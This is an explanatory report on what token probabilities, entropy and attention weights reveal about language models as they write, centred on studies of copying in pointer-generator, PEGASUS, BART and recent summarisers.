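# What token probabilities and attention weights reveal about a language model as it writes

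## What do token probabilities and attention weights measure?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the network computes two sets of numbers that an observer can save and study. The next-token distribution gives the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. The attention weights give the proportions in which parts of the network draw on different tokens in the text so far. A token trace is a step-by-step record of the probabilities, the weights or both for one generated text.

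Many of the founding experiments on token probabilities and attention weights date from 2017 to 2022 and used translation and summarisation models. These measures are appealing because the model already computes them, so reading them takes almost no extra computation, and because they seem to show where an output is unreliable and which source words it depends on. Both have exact definitions, and it is easy to read more into them than those definitions allow.

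### One step of generation

Take a prompt of a few sentences. Software cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, lay out what happens next. A stack of layers revises the vectors, and in every layer each position takes in information from earlier positions. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

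$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 5.0, 1.1 and 0.4. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 3.0 and 1.5, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Real vocabularies are far larger (GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens), but the arithmetic is the same. Adding 10 to all three scores would change nothing, since softmax depends only on the differences between them. A probability of 0.97 therefore means that one token scored much higher than the others at this position, not that the finished sentence has a 97% chance of being true. How closely stated probabilities match the rate of correct predictions is a separate property called calibration.

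A decoding procedure then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.02 comes up about once in fifty draws. The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

Each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output. *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, a tutorial for the Python library eli5, gives an example in which GPT-4o had to extract a table lamp's properties from a product description that never mentioned a price. When GPT-4o had to state a price straight away, the price tokens had low probabilities. When the prompt asked for an analysis of the likely price first, GPT-4o settled on 225 dollars in the analysis and then repeated that figure in its final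 answer with very high probability. The model had gained no new information about the lamp, and its uncertainty about the price showed up in the earlier tokens rather than in the final answer.

### Surprisal, entropy and sequence log-probability

Surprisal measures how improbable the produced token was. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the output before it, then

$$s_t = -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

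Entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads, whichever token the software then picks:

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is the expected surprisal of a token sampled from the distribution. Both entropy and surprisal are in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The distribution (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) has an entropy of about 0.15 nats, while the flatter (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20) has about 1.38, close to the maximum for four tokens. Low entropy and low surprisal usually occur together, and the 0.97 token has a surprisal of only 0.03 nats. But about one time in a hundred, sampling will produce the 0.01 token, whose surprisal is 4.6 nats even though the entropy is still 0.15. The least probable token in the flatter distribution has a surprisal of only 1.6 nats. Someone who marks doubtful words by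 entropy will therefore flag every token sampled from the flatter distribution but miss the 0.01 token, which marking by surprisal would catch.

*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a browser tool for close reading of model outputs. In one response by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a prompt about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino, the token at position 26 had a probability of 1.63%, or a surprisal of 5.9 bits. The tool displayed an entropy of only 1.64 bits for that position.

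Displayed entropies can be too low, though, because entropy depends on the whole distribution and a tool that works through a commercial service often receives only the top few candidates. In another run of the same prompt, LLMbench showed 2.315 bits for Gemini at position 26. The five listed candidates had probabilities of 15.11%, 13.91%, 12.80%, 11.76% and 11.76%, which leaves 34.7% for tokens off the list. Rescaling those five to sum to 1 gives the displayed 2.315 bits, which is close to the maximum of 2.32 bits for five candidates. Since no unlisted token can have had more than 11.76%, the entropy of the full distribution was at least 2.99 bits, and probably a good deal more. For GPT-4o, at position 26 of its own response, the tool showed 1.567 bits. The five candidates there covered 99.7% of the probability, so that figure is about right, and the actual gap between the two models was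 wider than the displayed one.

Surprisal and entropy also depend only on the probabilities of tokens, regardless of what the tokens mean. Liang and colleagues give the example of "10 cents" and the same amount written with a dollar sign. If a model splits its probability evenly between the two, this adds 0.69 nats of entropy even though both answers mean the same thing.

To score a whole output, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which gives the probability of that exact text. The product shrinks with length: 100 tokens at 0.9 each come to about 0.00003. Researchers therefore often take logarithms and divide by the number of tokens $n$, which gives the sequence log-probability:

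$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool for auditing model outputs, summarises confidence in a whole answer as the average surprisal with the sign reversed.

Averaging logarithms and averaging probabilities give different results. For example, suppose two outputs of two words each have word probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, but their mean log-probabilities are −1.20 and −0.69, because the logarithm of 0.1 is very low. Converting these means back to probabilities gives 0.3 for the uneven pair and 0.5 for the even one.

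Averaging log-probabilities over a long output can hide a very unlikely token. If an answer has 49 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.01, its average log-probability is −0.10, almost the same as if every token had a probability of 0.9. The average doesn't show that one token was unlikely, even if that token is a date or a dosage.

### Attention weights

Probabilities come out at the end of a step. Attention weights arise inside it, in units called attention heads, of which each layer has many working in parallel. For the current position a head computes a query vector $q$. For every position it can read, it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The weight on position $j$ is

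$$a_j = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key lists. This is softmax again, applied to positions in the text where the earlier formula had tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose $d_k$ is 64 and the query's products with three positions are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One can compute an entropy for these too. Attention entropy, here 0.83 nats out of a possible 1.10, measures how widely a head spreads its weight.

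The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions and passes the result through one more matrix to the rest of the network. How much each vector contributes therefore depends on its length as well as its attention weight. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.067. A weight of 0.09 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.45, nearly seven times as long. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention can explain an output at all.

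The tokens a head can draw on depend on the model's design. In the transformer translation models of 2017 and the years after, an encoder network processed the source sentence and a decoder network generated the translation. The decoder had cross-attention heads, whose queries came from the unfinished translation and whose keys and values came from the source. Each set of weights covered only the source tokens and summed to 1, so it was natural to draw them as a grid, with the source words along one side and the translated words along the other. The same models also used self-attention, in which positions in a text draw on other positions in the same text.

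Most of today's large language models have only a decoder, so they have no exact equivalent of a cross-attention map. The instructions, the document to summarise and the summary so far form one sequence, and every head uses self-attention over the positions up to the current one. A researcher can extract the block of weights from the summary to the document, but its rows no longer sum to 1. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on the instructions and the summary's earlier words, only 0.3 remains for the document, and rescaling that 0.3 to 1 would hide how little weight the head gave the document.

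A model also produces many attention maps. The base version of the original transformer had 6 decoder layers with 8 cross-attention heads each, which gives 48 maps for every translation. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads, or 9,216. Each head has its own learned matrices, and two heads in the same layer can put their weight on quite different words. A single picture of "the attention" therefore shows either one head or an average over several. If one head puts all its weight on "river" and another puts all its weight on "bank", their average shows half on each, which neither head does. Above the first layer, the vector at each position also carries information from other positions, so a weight on the position of "bank" in layer 20 is no longer simply a weight on the word "bank".

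### How a coloured display works

Visualization tools usually show token probabilities by colouring the text. GLTR, which Sebastian Gehrmann, Hendrik Strobelt and Alexander Rush built in 2019 to help readers spot machine-written text, ran a passage through a language model and coloured each word by its rank among the model's predictions. Words in the top ten were green, those in the rest of the top hundred yellow, those in the rest of the top thousand red, and all others purple. BertViz, which Jesse Vig published the same year, shows attention by drawing lines between words, with stronger lines for higher weights. A separate view shows all layers and heads as a grid of thumbnails. Willison (2023), in *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*, recommended a later video essay by Linus Lee that colours each word by how improbable it is under GPT-2.

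The 2026 tools use the same principle with different cut-offs. LLMbench leaves tokens above roughly 70% probability plain and shades the rest from pale yellow through orange to deep red. LLM-FACETS has five tiers, with boundaries at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The choice of scale matters, as four possible tokens show.

| Token | GLTR | LLMbench | LLM-FACETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.97, ranked first | green | plain | dark green |
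| Probability 0.65, ranked first | green | pale yellow | light green |
| Probability 0.30, ranked first | green | around orange | orange |
| Probability 0.01, ranked third | green | deep red | red |

GLTR's color scale suits its purpose of detecting machine-written text, since a model could easily have written a word it ranks third. The green that marks such a word would be useless to an auditor looking for weak spots in an answer.

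Some words consist of several tokens. Suppose a model writes the surname of the lamp's designer, Berntsen, in three tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.99. LLMbench and LLM-FACETS colour each token separately, but a tool that colours whole words has to combine the probabilities. Multiplying them gives 0.18, the probability of this sequence of tokens, which is red on the LLM-FACETS scale. Taking the lowest value gives 0.2, which is orange, and taking the arithmetic mean gives 0.70, which is light green. Of the three methods, only multiplication follows from the definition of the probabilities, though it makes long words look worse than short ones.

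Colour alone does not show which other tokens were likely, so LLM-FACETS displays the exact log-probability and the leading alternatives when the user hovers over a token, and LLMbench opens a panel with them on a click. At position 26 of the Calvino responses, for example, Gemini followed "particularly" with "concerning", at 11.76%, which is deep in the red on either scale. The alternatives included "the", "through" and "in". GPT-4o wrote "and" at 49.27%, with a full stop as the runner-up at 37.19%. Neither choice affected a factual claim about Calvino. Berry cautions that high entropy may mark a real fork in the argument, a choice of syntax or an arbitrary pick among near-synonyms, and that the display does not show which.

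### What changes the numbers

Temperature is a setting that divides all the scores by a constant before softmax. At a temperature of 2, the scores 5.0, 1.1 and 0.4 become 2.5, 0.55 and 0.2, the probabilities flatten to 0.80, 0.11 and 0.08, and the entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.63 nats. At 0.5, the top token has a probability above 0.999 and the entropy falls below 0.005. At 0, the software always takes the top token. The eli5 tutorial reports many more low-probability tokens in GPT-4o's analysis of the lamp at temperature 1 than at 0. We learn nothing new about the model from this difference, because sampling at temperature 1 is expected to pick tokens other than the top one some of the time.

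Truncated sampling removes improbable tokens before the draw and rescales the rest. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the highest probability. xAI, which makes the Grok models, documented this option for its own service in July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). With a fraction of 0.05, min-p removes the two less probable tokens from (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), where the threshold is 0.0485, and the remaining token then has a probability of 1 and a surprisal of 0. It removes nothing from (0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20), where the threshold is 0.015. A saved trace is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the software recorded the probabilities before or after these adjustments.

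Vocabulary size sets the highest possible entropy, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000. It also affects how text is split into tokens. Suppose one model has "Copenhagen" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, while another splits it into two tokens with probabilities 0.25 and 1.0. Both give the word the same probability, but the mean log-probability per token is −1.39 for the first and −0.69 for the second. Berry also points out that GPT-4o and Gemini divide text into different units, so "position 26" falls at different places in the two texts. It is fairer to add up the log-probabilities over the same stretch of text and divide by its number of words or characters.

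### Which providers return probabilities

OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, shows that with log-probabilities on, a token's record contains the token, its bytes, its log-probability and a list of top alternatives. Not all of OpenAI's strongest recent models offer this. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out requests for log-probabilities unless they set "reasoning effort", which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, which implies that they can still return log-probabilities with reasoning off. But the documentation of AI SDK, a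 third-party toolkit, lists the feature as unsupported on GPT-6 and all later models. OpenAI's guide is the better authority on OpenAI's models, but a developer would do well to test. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested older models got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, though several of these models returned server errors when users requested more than one alternative.

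Google opened access to Gemini's token probabilities, then closed it on newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform would return probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Developers later found that they couldn't get these from the Gemini 3 models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug or a decision, and a reply described it as intended behaviour for all 3.X models. It is less clear whether Gemini 2.5 still returns the probabilities. J_Kvt still got log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped on 2.5 as well.

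Anthropic does not provide log-probabilities. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer for sending OpenAI-style requests to Claude models, and lists the log-probability request as ignored and the corresponding response field as always empty. Berry also found that the public Claude interface does not return them. Lucas and colleagues name DeepSeek and xAI as providers that do, and LLMbench obtains them for selected models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

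OpenAI's record for a token doesn't include attention weights. To read those or the full next-token distribution, researchers generally need a model whose parameters they can download and run. A small model can run on a laptop. The eli5 tutorial, for example, gets its token probabilities from a compressed 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a local server for Mac computers.

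## Can token probabilities show when a summariser is copying?

A summariser is a model that shortens a text, and it can copy the text's words or write new ones. One summariser from 2017 computed a number at every step for how much it was copying, so researchers could compare copying directly with the model's uncertainty. Most later summarisers have no such number, so researchers have had to infer copying from the wording. In these later models, entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, tends to be low when the model copies. But the link is too loose to show whether a particular word was copied, and nobody appears to have tested it on the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

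### The copy switch

The pointer-generator network in *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) is a recurrent model, a design that transformers later replaced. Its encoder reads the article one word at a time, and its decoder writes the summary. At each step, the decoder computes a single set of attention weights over the article and uses them to take a weighted average of the encoder's vectors. From this average and its own internal state, it computes a probability for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary.

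An ordinary summariser of that time could not write any word outside its vocabulary. When See and colleagues' baseline model summarised an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, it replaced his name with a marker for unknown words. It also wrote that his administration was confident it could destabilise Nigeria's economy, where the article had "thwart criminals". The word "thwart" was in the vocabulary but rare.

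The pointer-generator adds a second route to the output. It treats the attention weights as probabilities over the article's words, and mixes them with the vocabulary distribution:

$$P(w) = p_{\text{gen}}\,G(w) + (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,C(w)$$

Here $G(w)$ is the probability that the vocabulary distribution gives to the word $w$, and $C(w)$ is the total attention weight on every place where $w$ occurs in the article. The switch $p_{\text{gen}}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the averaged vector, the decoder's state and the previous word. This adds 1,153 parameters to the baseline's 21.5 million.

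Suppose $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.2 and the article contains "win" twice, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. If the vocabulary distribution gives "win" a probability of 0.10, its final probability is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58. Copying supplies 0.56 of that, or 97%. It supplies all of the probability for a word outside the vocabulary, such as "Buhari", and none for a word that is absent from the article.

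See and colleagues found that in practice the network copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, rebuilt the model and found that over half of its copied words belonged to runs of more than ten words, compared with 10% in the human summaries. Only 2.2% of its words were not in the article, compared with 14.8% for the humans. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018) confirmed that the network worked mostly by copying phrases and sentences.

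The average $p_{\text{gen}}$ rose from about 0.30 to 0.53 during training but was only 0.17 when the finished network wrote summaries by itself. See and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the decoder's input. During training, the decoder receives the previous word of the human summary, but afterwards it receives the previous word of the network's own output. If that output has begun to follow a sentence from the article, the next word of that sentence is an obvious continuation.

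### Two datasets, two kinds of summariser

How much a summariser copies depends heavily on its training examples. See and colleagues used CNN/DailyMail, which has 287,226 training pairs of news articles and summaries. The articles average 781 tokens. The summaries are bullet points from the two news sites and average 56 tokens. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset built to discourage copying. It contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with its introductory sentence removed and used as the summary of the rest.

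In XSum's summaries, 36% of the words and 83% of the bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) do not occur in the article. For the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the figures are about 17% and 54%. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) reports similar figures for new words, 39% for XSum and 17% for CNN and Daily Mail, but from only 50 documents per dataset.

These differences change which strategy scores well. On CNN/DailyMail, copying an article's first three sentences scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the human summary. See and colleagues' best model scored 39.5. On XSum, copying the first remaining sentence scored only 16.3.

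Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, compared See and colleagues' released pointer-generator, trained on CNN/DailyMail, with one they trained on XSum. For every word of the test summaries, they recorded $p_{\text{gen}}$, the entropy of the vocabulary distribution and the entropy of the copy distribution.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $p_{\text{gen}}$ | 0.204 | 0.828 |
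| Correlation of $p_{\text{gen}}$ with vocabulary entropy | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Correlation of $p_{\text{gen}}$ with copy entropy | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Variance in $p_{\text{gen}}$ explained by part of speech | 59.3% | 23.0% |
| Variance in $p_{\text{gen}}$ explained by sentence structure | 20.4% | 4.9% |

The XSum model mostly chose words from its vocabulary and copied from the source only for a few kinds of text, such as the opening of a quotation or the name of a rollercoaster, the Smiler. The CNN/DailyMail model mostly copied, and used its vocabulary for only a few kinds of text.

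### Is the switch highest at times of uncertainty?

See and colleagues had remarked that $p_{\text{gen}}$ is highest at times of uncertainty, such as at the beginnings of sentences, at the joins between copied fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short. The later figures fit the joins and full stops better than they fit the general statement.

On both datasets, $p_{\text{gen}}$ tended to be high when the entropy of the vocabulary distribution was low, that is, when the distribution already favoured a few words. See and colleagues' remark could still be true of uncertainty about what to copy, and on XSum the correlation of 0.54 between $p_{\text{gen}}$ and copy entropy supports that reading. But they were describing a CNN/DailyMail model, and on that dataset the correlation is 0.12, so copy entropy by itself accounts for about 1% of the variance in $p_{\text{gen}}$.

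Full stops account for much of the pattern on CNN/DailyMail. Of the tokens with $p_{\text{gen}}$ above 0.95, 92.1% were sentence-final punctuation. The mean $p_{\text{gen}}$ for sentence-final tokens was 0.915, and they made up about 5% of the total, so the other 95% must have averaged about 0.17. Wilber and colleagues found that the vocabulary distribution usually had low entropy at punctuation, so the punctuation predictions were mostly confident.

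The switch also rose at boundaries between phrases, which fits the remark about joins. Wilber and colleagues measured how far apart neighbouring words were in the sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and found that $p_{\text{gen}}$ increased with that distance. $p_{\text{gen}}$ was lowest for currency signs, number signs, interjections and proper names. Part of speech alone predicted it better than both entropies together, which explained 27.4% of the variance. A high value on CNN/DailyMail is therefore a better sign of a full stop or comma than of new wording.

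### Why a high value can still reproduce the source

Wilber and colleagues examined every five-token sequence ending in sentence-final punctuation. In the model's summaries, 52% of these sequences also occurred in the article, compared with 12% in the human summaries. The switch favoured generating from the vocabulary at nearly every full stop, even though about half of the full stops ended a sequence that matched the article.

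A summary can match the article exactly even when the copying term contributes little, because the vocabulary distribution also depends on the article. The decoder computes that distribution from an attention-weighted average of the encoder's vectors, so attention to a passage can raise the vocabulary probabilities of the passage's own words. Suppose $p_{\text{gen}}$ is 0.95, the vocabulary distribution gives a full stop a probability of 0.9, and the attention weights on the article's full stops sum to 0.3. The final probability of a full stop is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, and the copying term supplies less than 2% of it.

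To see what the vocabulary route could do without copying, Wilber and colleagues raised the switch's value, $p_{\text{gen}}$. They set a minimum, $p_{\min}$, and replaced each $p_{\text{gen}}$ with $p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\,p_{\text{gen}}$. With a minimum of 0.5, for example, 0.2 becomes 0.6.

One randomly chosen article was about Raheem Sterling, a 20-year-old Liverpool footballer who was not ready to sign a new contract and had managed six goals that season. With no minimum, the summary was made of shortened sentences from the article. With a minimum of 0.25 or 0.5, the wording still came from the article, but the sentence about six goals appeared twice. At 0.75, "contract" became "deal" and "managed" became "scored". The summary also included another sentence in which Sterling had three goals.

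With the minimum set to 1, which switches copying off, the summary no longer mentioned Sterling. It began with a match between Manchester United and Manchester City, continued with a 19-year-old who had scored four goals and then three, and ended with an invitation to click for Premier League news. The human summary of this article also ends with a "click here" line, so the network had probably learned such endings from its training data. Other sampled articles gave similar results.

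The network could therefore keep to the article's wording when copying had at most half the weight, but it could not write an accurate summary with copying turned off. Training on XSum did not fix this. Wilber and colleagues' XSum model wrote that firefighters were still searching for a man, although the article described the rescue in the past tense.

### Summarisers without a switch

PEGASUS and BART, two of the strongest summarisers of 2020, are encoder-decoder transformers with no explicit copy operation. In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) studied versions of both models for the CNN/DailyMail and XSum datasets, using 10,000 generation steps for each pairing of model and dataset. Because neither model marks which words it copies, they paired each new word with the word before it and called the bigram "existing" if it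 occurs in the article and "novel" if it doesn't.

Xu and colleagues compared these labels with the entropy of the next-token distribution. PEGASUS has a vocabulary of 96,103 tokens and BART only 50,265. To make the comparison fairer, they used a top-p cut of 0.95 to keep only the most likely tokens, called the nucleus, then rescaled those tokens' probabilities and computed the entropy from them.

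Calculating entropy over only the nucleus removes small differences between confident predictions. For example, the entropy of the distribution (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) drops from 0.15 nats to exactly 0, because its nucleus contains only the first token. Nucleus entropies from one study are therefore not comparable with full entropies from another.

On CNN/DailyMail, the median entropy was 0.95 nats for existing bigrams and 2.27 for novel ones, equivalent to even choices among about 2.6 and 9.7 tokens. The gap was much smaller on XSum, where the medians were 1.20 and 1.75 nats, equivalent to about 3.3 and 5.8 tokens.

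This can be consistent with the pointer-generator results, where low vocabulary entropy went with less weight on copying, because the two studies measured different entropies. Wilber and colleagues measured the entropy of the vocabulary part alone, while Xu and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's complete output distribution. When a pointer-generator copies an unusual surname, the vocabulary part may be spread over many wrong words while the attention weights concentrate on the right one, so the final mixture can have low entropy. Wilber and colleagues thought the PEGASUS and BART results agreed with their own and suggested that their findings extend beyond pointer-generators, though they found the XSum results harder to interpret.

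The medians do not give a reliable cut-off for single words. Half of the existing bigrams on XSum had an entropy of 1.20 or more, and half of the novel ones had 1.75 or less. A low value is also more likely to indicate copying if the summariser copies often. Suppose a cut-off flags 60% of existing bigrams and 30% of novel ones. If 90% of a summariser's bigrams are existing, about 95% of the flagged ones will be existing. If only 20% are existing, the figure falls to 33%.

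### Where in the sentence entropy falls

Entropy was highest at the start of a sentence and lowest at the end. On CNN/DailyMail it dropped below 2 nats after the first fifth of the sentence, while on XSum it did not fall much until after the first four fifths. Xu and colleagues concluded from these curves and their reading of the summaries that the CNN/DailyMail models make a few uncertain choices that determine which article sentence to copy, then copy it with little uncertainty. PEGASUS had lower entropy than BART at the start of CNN/DailyMail sentences and more steps below 1 nat overall, although the two models' ROUGE scores were similar.

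Entropy can be high at the start of a copied sentence. If an article has ten sentences worth repeating, the first word of the summary is hard to predict even when the model goes on to copy one of them in full. A reader who took high entropy as a sign of new wording would wrongly conclude that the first word was not copied.

Entropy also varies with grammar. For PEGASUS, Xu and colleagues counted the phrase boundaries between each pair of neighbouring words. The next word usually had low entropy within a phrase, and entropy tended to rise with the number of boundaries. In the phrase "16 felony counts", the three words had entropies of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01. In another summary, the clause "who has not been identified" averaged 2.2, while the commas around it had entropies of 0.4 and 0.1.

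Copying could explain the low entropy in "16 felony counts", since exact figures and charges normally come from the article. But "counts" is also a likely word after "felony" in any crime report. Entropy varies with a word's position in the sentence and in the phrase, and the comparison of medians does not control for either.

### Attention to the article

Xu and colleagues also looked for copying in the cross-attention from summary to article. They added up the weights of all heads in all layers and excluded the 5% of article tokens that most often received high weight. They did this because heads often put weight on full stops and end markers at many steps.

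The remaining attention was most concentrated where the prediction entropy was between 0 and 0.5 nats. Attention entropy rose with prediction entropy up to about 1.5 nats and then levelled off, except for BART on CNN/DailyMail. When the model put most of its probability on one next word, its attention usually covered fewer places in the article.

They then measured how much attention fell on particular words. When prediction entropy was low, much of the attention lay on article tokens that matched either the token the model had just written or the one it was about to write. This suggested that the model copies in two steps, first finding its latest word in the article and then taking the word that follows. After writing "felony", for example, it would find "felony" in the article and take the next word, "counts".

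The pattern is consistent with copying but does not prove it. Xu and colleagues thought attention entropy probably did not cause low prediction entropy. Their totals also combine many heads, so they do not show whether one head finds "felony" and another supplies "counts". A large attention weight can also contribute little to the output, depending on the value vector, as discussed earlier. Later work provides stronger evidence because it tested individual copying and retrieval heads by switching them off.

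### What a matching bigram leaves open

A summariser can produce a word that matches the article without copying it. If the article mentions New York and the summariser has just written "New", "York" is the likely next word even for a model without access to the article. Phrases such as "of the" occur in nearly every news story. Such pairs count as existing bigrams and tend to have low entropy because they are common in English. Some of the gap between the medians could therefore come from the predictability of common phrases rather than from copying.

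The test can also wrongly count an accurately copied name or figure as new wording if the word next to it has changed. One of See and colleagues' summaries says that Andy Murray "defeated dominic thiem 3-6 6-4, 6-1". The article contains Thiem's full name and the score, but not the word "defeated", so the bigram "defeated dominic" counts as novel. So does "thiem 3-6", because those words are not next to each other in the article.

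Longer matches are better evidence of copying. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu et al., 2025) uses two measures that together distinguish long matches from scattered ones. Copy coverage is the share of an answer's tokens that belong to any copied fragment. Copy density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths, divided by the length of the answer. A 20-token answer with ten copied tokens has a coverage of 0.5 however those tokens are arranged, but its density is 5 if they form one run and 0.5 if they are all separate.

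The pointer-generator's runs of more than ten matching words are very unlikely to be coincidences. PEGASUS and BART learned a similar habit from CNN/DailyMail. Xu and colleagues read the summaries and found that they consisted largely of article passages with minor cuts, so most of the bigrams that also appeared in the article were probably copied. On XSum, where the models paraphrased and combined separate details, a matching bigram is weaker evidence of copying. Even a long match can come from memory if the article quotes a text that was also in the training data. To distinguish copying from memory, one has to remove the article and see whether the prediction changes.

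### Current language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison on summaries by current large language models, but these models still copy. *Not too long do read* (2025) compares summaries of scientific abstracts and reports that every language model tested used fewer new word sequences than the human authors did. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were among those that kept closer to the abstracts.

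The closest recent evidence concerns text in general rather than summaries. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines tokens that models predicted well even though similar contexts were rare in training. In its examples, the last few tokens before the predicted one had occurred earlier in the same text, followed by the same continuation, so a simple copying mechanism would be enough to predict it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that a group of predictions with almost zero entropy emerges as models read more of a text. Copying could produce some of these predictions, but the measurements do not separate it from other causes.

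*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that entropy fell to low values as models repeated a passage over and over. But two kinds of prompt led to exactly the same repeated text with different probabilities and entropies, most clearly in the early repetitions. This is a reason to be cautious about using token probabilities to detect copying.

There is also reason to expect different numbers from a new test, because PEGASUS and BART had trained on each dataset's own summaries, while a current model usually works from an instruction. Most current models also have no cross-attention, so a test of "index, then read off" would have to use self-attention from the summary back to the article. Iyer and Caragea (2026) note in *BLooP* that the software that runs these models efficiently often does not keep the full attention matrix, which makes such a test harder.

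Meanwhile, engineers have built the connection between entropy and copying into new systems. T.Y.S.S, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, add a copy distribution to two 7-billion-parameter language models without any retraining. They compare the model's current internal vector with the stored vectors for each position in the source, and give probability to the tokens that followed the closest matches. The model's own distribution receives the weight

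$$\lambda_t = \exp\left(-\frac{H_t}{\log |V|}\right)$$

where $H_t$ is its entropy and $|V|$ the vocabulary size. The copy distribution receives the rest. With a vocabulary of 32,000, an entropy of 0.95 nats gives copying a weight of about 9%, and 2.27 nats gives it about 20%, before a smoothing step that averages over recent tokens.

On five legal datasets, this varying weight improved correctness and faithfulness to the source compared with a fixed weight. Entropy is therefore useful for deciding when to add copying. The rule gives copying more weight when the model's own distribution has high entropy, much as the pointer-generator did when vocabulary entropy was high. Xu and colleagues observed the opposite pattern, so it would be misleading here to treat low entropy in the model's own distribution as a sign of copying.

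Iyer and Caragea use the existing-bigram test to change the output. At each step, their method adds a constant to the score of every token that would complete a bigram from the source. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant is 3, which multiplies a token's odds against the unboosted tokens by about 20. If only one token qualifies, this would raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.51. Human judges found the resulting summaries more faithful to the articles. However, a probability saved after this step partly reflects the boost, so it is not independent evidence that the model was inclined to copy.

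Long and colleagues come closest to separating the article's influence from that of the model's training. They run a model with and without the source text and record the leading candidate tokens at each step. They count tokens that appear in the source as knowledge from the context, and use tokens that the model predicts without the source as a proxy for knowledge from training. Like the bigram test, the first measure can count a token as coming from the source when the model would have written it anyway. The run without the source can reveal such cases by showing which tokens the model still predicts.

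## Did a confident word come from the source or from the model's training?

A high probability alone doesn't show whether a word came from the source or from the model's training, because either can make a word equally likely. In a summary of a story about London's 2016 mayoral election, one model gave a probability of 0.99 to both "Cameron" after "David" and "Khan" after "Sadiq". When researchers removed the article, "Khan" stayed at 0.99 and "Cameron" fell to 0.01. This kind of comparison can show that a source mattered, but it is much less reliable for showing that a source did not matter, especially when the model has already learned the same information in training.

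### Running a summariser without its article

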